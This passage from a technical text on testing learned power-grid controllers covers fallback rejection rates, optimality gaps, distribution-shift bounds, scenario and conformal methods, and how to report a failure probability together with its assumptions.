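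The solved cases provide little evidence about frequency control either, because the simulation forces generation to match load at every step, which keeps frequency close to 60 hertz whichever controller is used. The conventional controller passed all 21 cases too. The cases do show that losing a large generator rarely made the learned controller propose an action that its own checks would reject. The rule of three cannot be used to extend this result to other outages, because Shamseldein chose the largest generators instead of drawing outages at random.

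Other experiments show that the learned part can easily stop contributing. The table gives the share of its proposals that the checks rejected as the grid's inertia changed. It expresses inertia as the number of seconds the energy in the spinning machines could supply their rated output.

| Inertia | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| 5.2 s (original grid) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 s | 99.9% |
| 3.1 s (main test) | 1.6% |
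| 2.1 s | 11.5% |

Shamseldein attributes the high rejection rates to the controller having learned on the grid with 3.1 seconds of inertia. However, he also reports that inertia in the training data varied between 3 and 8 seconds, a range that includes both values at which nearly all proposals failed. Rejections also rose sharply when load fell to between 80% and 90% of normal, although the training data included loads down to 85%. The controller can therefore fail under conditions within the range of its training data.

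A second version, trained with different settings, had 95% to 100% of its proposals rejected. The grid still performed acceptably because the conventional controller supplied nearly all the control actions. A test of any learned controller with a fallback should therefore report how often the fallback acts and also run the fallback alone for comparison.

The same applies to learned load shedding, which also needs a simulator in which voltage and frequency can collapse. To test it on unfamiliar faults, a tester should withhold whole locations and fault types from training. A random split could put a 0.10-second fault in the training set and a 0.11-second fault on the same line in the test set, so the test fault would hardly be new.

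### Measuring robustness

A simple measure of robustness is performance under disturbance divided by performance without it, as in the earlier example of disturbed measurements. In the 14-bus tests, this ratio is 4.7 / 87.3 = 5% for controllers trained without an opponent and 5.7 / 57.9 = 10% for those trained with one. The controllers trained with an opponent look twice as robust, mainly because they survive for less time when there is no disturbance. Reporting survival times both with and without disturbance avoids this problem.

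Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, measures something else, the distance between a controller and the best possible one. Let J be the average cost of the tested controller, J* the lowest cost that any controller could achieve, and L a number known to be no larger than J*. Then

0 ≤ J − J* ≤ J − L

Simulation gives J. To get L, Chertkov makes the problem easier by adding imaginary control power, for example at buses that have no generator, until the problem has a form that random sampling can solve. The best cost in this easier problem can't exceed J*, so it serves as the lower bound L.

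He applied this to a case in which the 118-bus grid suddenly loses 656.6 MW of load while power fluctuates randomly at every bus. Penalties cover the following three seconds and rise with deviations from the new steady state, strain on the lines and control effort. The controllers are simple formulas and are not learned. But the method only needs to simulate them, so it could also assess a neural network that makes continuous power adjustments, though not one that switches lines.

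With equal fluctuations everywhere, a simple generator controller was within 2.8% of the optimum. When fluctuations were larger at busier buses, the controller's cost J was 0.0407 and the lower bound L on the optimal cost was 0.0250, a gap of 39%. Chertkov then reweighted each generator's effort in the cost function to match the local fluctuations. The gap fell to 1.2% although J hardly changed, so a wide gap can come from a loose bound instead of a bad controller.

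A controller that is close to optimal can still be unsafe. In 29% of 192 runs (95% interval 23% to 36%), the controller with the 2.8% gap let the voltage angle across at least one line exceed 90 degrees. Beyond that point, a wider angle reduces the power that the line can carry, and the two ends may lose synchronism. Most of these excursions were brief or did not go much beyond 100 degrees, and holding the generators' outputs fixed did slightly worse, at 33%. Chertkov had deliberately stressed the grid by multiplying all power injections by four, so perhaps no controller could have done much better. He reports these probabilities as observations and does not certify them.

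Even the certified gaps are estimates, because L comes from random sampling, which tends to overstate L and so understate the gap. Chertkov also derives a strict 95% lower limit for L. In the case with the 39% gap, that limit is about 0.0006 instead of 0.0250, so the guaranteed gap would be over 98%.

### Tested outages and real ones

The outages in these tests are more frequent but simpler than real ones. In the 118-bus benchmark runs described earlier, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller faced 2,378 attacks on 22 lines in at most 764 simulated weeks. That is at least seven attacks per line per year, compared with roughly one outage event per line per year on the Bonneville network. A controller trained this way encounters many single outages but few of the combinations that occur in real events.

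| | In the tests | In real events |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | Usually one at a time | Several at once in 7% of Bonneville events, often at a shared substation |
| Time out of service | About two hours on average in the 118-bus benchmark | Over a month for most of Puerto Rico's lines after Hurricane Maria |
| Generators | One large unit | 1,702 units during Winter Storm Elliott |
| Load | One block of 657 MW, with voltages held fixed | 2,970 MW in Virginia, then 1,099 MW more as the voltage rose |
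| Voltage | Controlled by Grid2Op itself | Collapse in Spain and Portugal within 84 seconds |

Within Grid2Op, a tester could correct the first two differences by letting the opponent attack groups of lines that share a substation and by letting outages last for days. Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing the loss of each element in turn, or using an adversary designed for the particular controller, instead of random attacks. They also want overloads treated more realistically, because real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. Reproducing the voltage events would require a dynamic simulator that models protection systems, and a controller that can act on voltage.

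## How far simulation results carry over to conditions never recorded

More runs reduce only one of the errors in a simulated failure probability, the sampling error from drawing a finite number of scenarios. Three other errors stay the same size however long the campaign is:

- The scenario distribution may be wrong, for instance if it makes ice storms half as common as they really are.
- The simulator may be wrong, so that a scenario that would black out the real grid ends safely.
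- The generator that draws the scenarios may leave out a kind of event altogether.

### When the generator misses 0.5% of hours

Suppose 30,000 clean runs bound the failure probability at 1 in 10,000 per outage event. But 0.5% of real hours, about 44 a year, have conditions that the generator never draws. If nothing is assumed about those hours, the controller might fail in every event that occurs in them. With events spread evenly over the year, the overall bound is

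0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 1 ≈ 0.0051

This is about 50 times weaker than the campaign's own bound, and even an infinite number of runs would only lower it to 0.005.

Events may not be spread evenly, because unusual weather also breaks equipment. If outages are ten times as frequent in the missing hours, those hours contain 4.8% of all events, and the bound rises to about 0.048.

An error in the simulator can matter just as much. As explained earlier, even if 300 passed runs all pass again in a more detailed simulator, up to 1% of passes could be wrong, which is 100 times the original bound. Comparing the simulator with real measurements helps, but only for the conditions measured. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) develops such a comparison for digital twins (simulators of a specific real system) and warns that the comparison's results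 may mislead if conditions change between testing and use.

### Bounds that allow for a different distribution

Several bounds remain valid if the real distribution differs from the tested one by a limited amount. The simplest uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If this distance is at most ρ, then

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + ρ

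The missing hours alone put the two distributions at least 0.005 apart, so this bound can't be better than 0.0051 in the example.

A value of ρ is hard to justify. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating the distance between two distributions is impractical without knowing both probability densities. Even a tester who knew which event to look for could show that its probability is below 1 in 10,000 only with about 30,000 real outage events in which it never occurred. That is 48 years of records at the Bonneville rate of 623 events a year.

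Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, make a weaker assumption, that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α. The bound then increases by α. The assumption also covers simulator errors, because it concerns only how often runs fail. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, they made the starting position more variable than in the original runs, and the bounds kept their stated confidence as long as the failure rate rose by no more than α. They acknowledge that choosing α may be hard.

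Ignoring the difference between simulated and real failure rates makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the controller fails in 1 in 20,000 simulated events but 3 in 20,000 real ones. There is a 22% chance that 30,000 simulated runs would produce no failures, and the tester would then report an upper bound below the real failure rate.

For rare failures, it can be better to limit the ratio of each scenario's real probability to its simulated one. If no scenario is more than B times as likely in reality as in the campaign, the real failure probability is at most B times the simulated one. With B = 5, a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 2,000. A tester might defend this choice of B by comparing the frequency of severe storms in the generator with weather records. But the ratio is infinite for any real event that the generator can't produce, so the method needs a separate allowance for omitted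 events.

Distributionally robust methods instead calculate the highest failure probability among all distributions within a chosen distance of the tester's distribution. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their importance-sampling method calculates this worst case efficiently when the tester's distribution is normal.

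Suppose failure occurs when a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by five standard deviations, which has a probability of 1 in 3.5 million. If the real distribution may be up to 0.1 standard deviations away, the worst-case probability is about 1 in 375. With the limit at eight standard deviations, the original probability is below 1 in a quadrillion, but the worst case is still at least 1 in 6,400, because moving that share of the probability out to the limit stays within the allowed distance. Ahn and colleagues prove that the worst case generally falls this slowly. For very rare failures, the worst-case probability therefore depends almost entirely on the distance the tester chose.

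### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, uses the same random scenarios both to design something and to bound how often the design will fail on a new one. Suppose a convex design problem has d adjustable settings, and the design satisfies all N scenarios. The chance that its failure probability exceeds ε is then at most

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

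With one setting, this is the formula for campaigns without failures. With ten settings, a 95% bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 157,000 scenarios, compared with 30,000 for one setting.

Newer versions don't require a convex problem. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) base the bound on the smallest number of scenarios that would have produced the same design, instead of the number of settings. They also extend the bound to properties that weren't used in the design, such as a stricter performance target. However, the bound requires that adding a scenario the design already handles leaves the design unchanged. Reinforcement learning normally breaks this condition because every extra scenario slightly alters the network's weights. The approach is therefore better suited to setting a few thresholds in a grid controller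 than to training a neural network.

Conformal prediction uses past runs to set a limit on the load lost in the next one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version. The tester sorts the losses from K runs from smallest to largest and takes the value at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next run will lose no more than this with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 1 in 10,000, the tester needs at least 9,999 runs, and with exactly 9,999 the limit is the largest loss observed. This probability is an average over all the sets of K runs that the tester might have obtained. To be 95% confident in the limit from one set, the tester needs about 30,000 runs.

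*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) explains this similarity by showing that each method can reproduce the other's basic guarantee. Both guarantees hold for any distribution, but they require the new case to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so they don't hold when the distribution changes.

Lindemann and colleagues describe three versions of conformal prediction that tolerate a change:

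- Robust versions assume a maximum distance between the two distributions. For total variation, *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) gives a formula that, for many runs, amounts to subtracting the distance from δ. With a distance of 0.005, no finite limit is possible for δ = 1 in 10,000.
- Weighted versions need the exact likelihood ratio for each scenario, and assume that the same scenario still leads to the same outcomes. They can correct a wrong scenario distribution but not a wrong simulator.
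- Adaptive versions make no assumption about the distributions and raise the limit after each run that exceeds it. They guarantee only the average error rate in the long run, and for a grid the errors they learn from could be blackouts.

*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) combines the scenario approach with a Wasserstein distance to schedule storage services from parked electric cars. The schedule must withstand changes of up to R in each scenario. If the real distribution is within μ of the one that produced the scenarios, at most μ/R of the probability can move farther than R, so the paper adds μ/R to the failure bound. With μ = 0.001 and R up to 0.25, this adds at least 0.4 percentage points. Across 40 shifted distributions, the schedule's average failure rate stayed below the bound,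 while a schedule designed without allowing for these changes did much worse.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested text classifiers under two kinds of change. When the frequency of each kind of request changed, a classifier's precision fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the correct answers changed but the requests looked the same, reweighting could not help because there was no difference in the requests to correct for, and 2,000 monitoring checks detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time. A wrong simulator poses the same problem for a grid test, since the scenarios can look realistic while their simulated outcomes are wrong.

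### Extrapolating beyond the worst run

If no run fails, a tester can still record how close each came to failure and extrapolate with the generalised Pareto distribution introduced earlier. Suppose 1% of runs load a line above 90% of its limit, exceeding that level by two percentage points on average, and failure means reaching 110%. With the shape parameter ξ = 0, the estimated failure probability is 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 2.2 million. With ξ = 0.2 and the same average excess, it is 1 in 53,000, about 42 times as high.

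Estimates can be poor even when the data come from a simple, known distribution. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) tests an extreme-value method on gamma-distributed data. The method's upper bound was too low in 35% of repetitions for one small slice of the tail, and in 9.5% for another. A tester can also look for the worst case among distributions close to the fitted one, which Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) call a stress test of the model in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*. According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021), the answer may depend strongly on which distributions the tester allows.

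Extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the moderate values also produces the extreme ones. An overvoltage cascade like the one in Spain and Portugal violates that assumption. Suppose that on days when the voltage exceeds 435 kV, the excess follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 kV. Extrapolation then gives such a day a chance of e⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 3.3 million, of reaching 450 kV. But if power plants start to disconnect at 440 kV, and this always drives the voltage past 450 kV, the real chance is e⁻⁵, or 1 in 150. No number of measurements below 440 kV would reveal this. A learned controller can create a similar threshold if it opens the wrong line whenever loading passes 97%.

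### Why average loss is hard to estimate

Blackout sizes vary so much that their average is uncertain even if no new mechanism appears. Carreras and colleagues found that in western North America, the probability that a blackout exceeds a given size falls roughly in inverse proportion to that size. Blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MW are about a tenth as common as those of 100 to 1,000 MW but ten times as large, so the two groups contribute about equally to the average. If costs rise faster than size, because large blackouts last longer, large blackouts account for most of the average cost.

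The 111 blackouts of at least 100 MW recorded over 22 years had an estimated mean size of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW. With five such blackouts a year, a one-year average falls within 500 MW of the true mean only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average does so 53% of the time. Estimating the mean with a relative standard error of 10% would take 900 blackouts, or 180 years of records. A simulation with the same spread of sizes would also have to produce 900 failures, nine times as many as it takes to estimate the failure probability to the same precision.

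The largest possible event could also change the result. The largest blackout in the data was 30,390 MW, while losing the whole western grid would be a blackout of about 150,000 MW. When Carreras and colleagues added one hypothetical blackout of that size, the estimated risk from blackouts above 1,000 MW doubled if cost was proportional to size, and rose almost fivefold if cost grew with size to the power 1.5. No blackout of a whole interconnection has occurred, so we can't tell from the data whether such events are rare or practically impossible.

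### Asking experts

Bell, Bedford and colleagues (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, used expert judgement to estimate the probability that a large power system would shut down completely. They expected experts to find this probability too hard to judge directly, so they divided the estimate into steps. Their event tree starts from low frequency, low voltage, overloads or oscillations. It then branches on whether operators correct the problem, whether outages cascade, and whether the cascade brings down the whole system.

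Eleven experts attended a day-and-a-half workshop. For each question, they gave a best estimate and a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. They discussed the anonymised answers the next morning and then estimated again. They also answered questions about past incidents for which the organisers knew the correct values, and estimates from experts who judged their own uncertainty well received more weight.

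The resulting probability is confidential, so it can't serve as a benchmark for a controller. In the published examples, discussion narrowed some ranges and widened others, and the experts reached no consensus on one question. Bell and colleagues concluded that the workshop was too short and that experience of operating a grid mattered most, because so much depended on whether operators would correct a problem in time. Nobody has comparable experience with learned controllers. A simulation campaign could estimate how likely a controller is to correct a problem in time, and experts could estimate the other steps.

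Experts can also leave out a mechanism. Bell and colleagues did not include high voltage among the starting conditions because they knew of no major disturbance to which it had contributed. They noted that it could disconnect generators and so lead to a condition on their list. Five years later, high voltage started the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Past rates of low frequency would have given little warning of the blackout.

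### Whether to give a number at all

One view is that such numbers give false precision. A bound of 0.0051 looks like a measurement, although 0.005 of it comes from an assumption about hours nobody has simulated, and people may repeat the number without mentioning the assumption. Carreras and colleagues similarly object to summarising highly variable blackout data in a single figure.

The opposing argument is that an operator who approves or rejects a controller is judging these risks anyway. If the 0.5% is written down, a meteorologist can challenge it, and anyone can recalculate the bound with 2%. Bell and colleagues suggest using their estimate to evaluate investments in preventing blackouts and restoring power, decisions that someone has to make with or without a number.

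Stated assumptions seem better, as long as they are reported with the result. If the decision is the same for every plausible value of an assumption, the exact value doesn't matter. If the decision would be different at 0.5% than at 2%, the calculation can't settle the decision, but it does show which question needs more work.

### Reporting the result with its assumptions

The table sets out a hypothetical result for a controller.

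| Source of error | Evidence or assumption | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 30,000 runs without a failure | 0.0001 |
| Simulator | 3,000 passed runs, chosen at random, also pass in a dynamic simulator | Adds 0.001 |
| Scenario distribution | Assumption: no included scenario is more than 3 times as likely in reality | Multiplies both by 3 |
| Omitted events | Assumption: 0.5% of real events, all ending in failure | Adds 0.005 |

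The overall bound is

3 × (0.0001 + 0.001) + 0.005 = 0.0083

The first two rows each hold with 95% confidence, so together they hold with at least 90% confidence. The result also assumes that the dynamic simulator is correct. Running four times as many scenarios would lower the bound only to 0.0081.

Carreras and colleagues recommend explaining blackout risk with counts of events, such as 18 of 1,000 blackouts over 200 years exceeding 10,000 MW. At 623 outage events a year, the bound of 0.0083 allows up to five controller failures a year, while the sampling bound alone allows one every 16 years. The tester should add that most of the five are allowed because evidence is missing, not because failures were observed.

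The tester can reduce the largest term, which covers omitted events, by having the controller hand over to human operators whenever conditions fall outside the generator's range. The tester can then use the operators' failure rate for those events instead of assuming certain failure. If that rate is 1%, the term falls from 0.005 to 0.00005 and the overall bound to about 0.0034. But this works only if the controller recognises such conditions in time, which needs a separate test.
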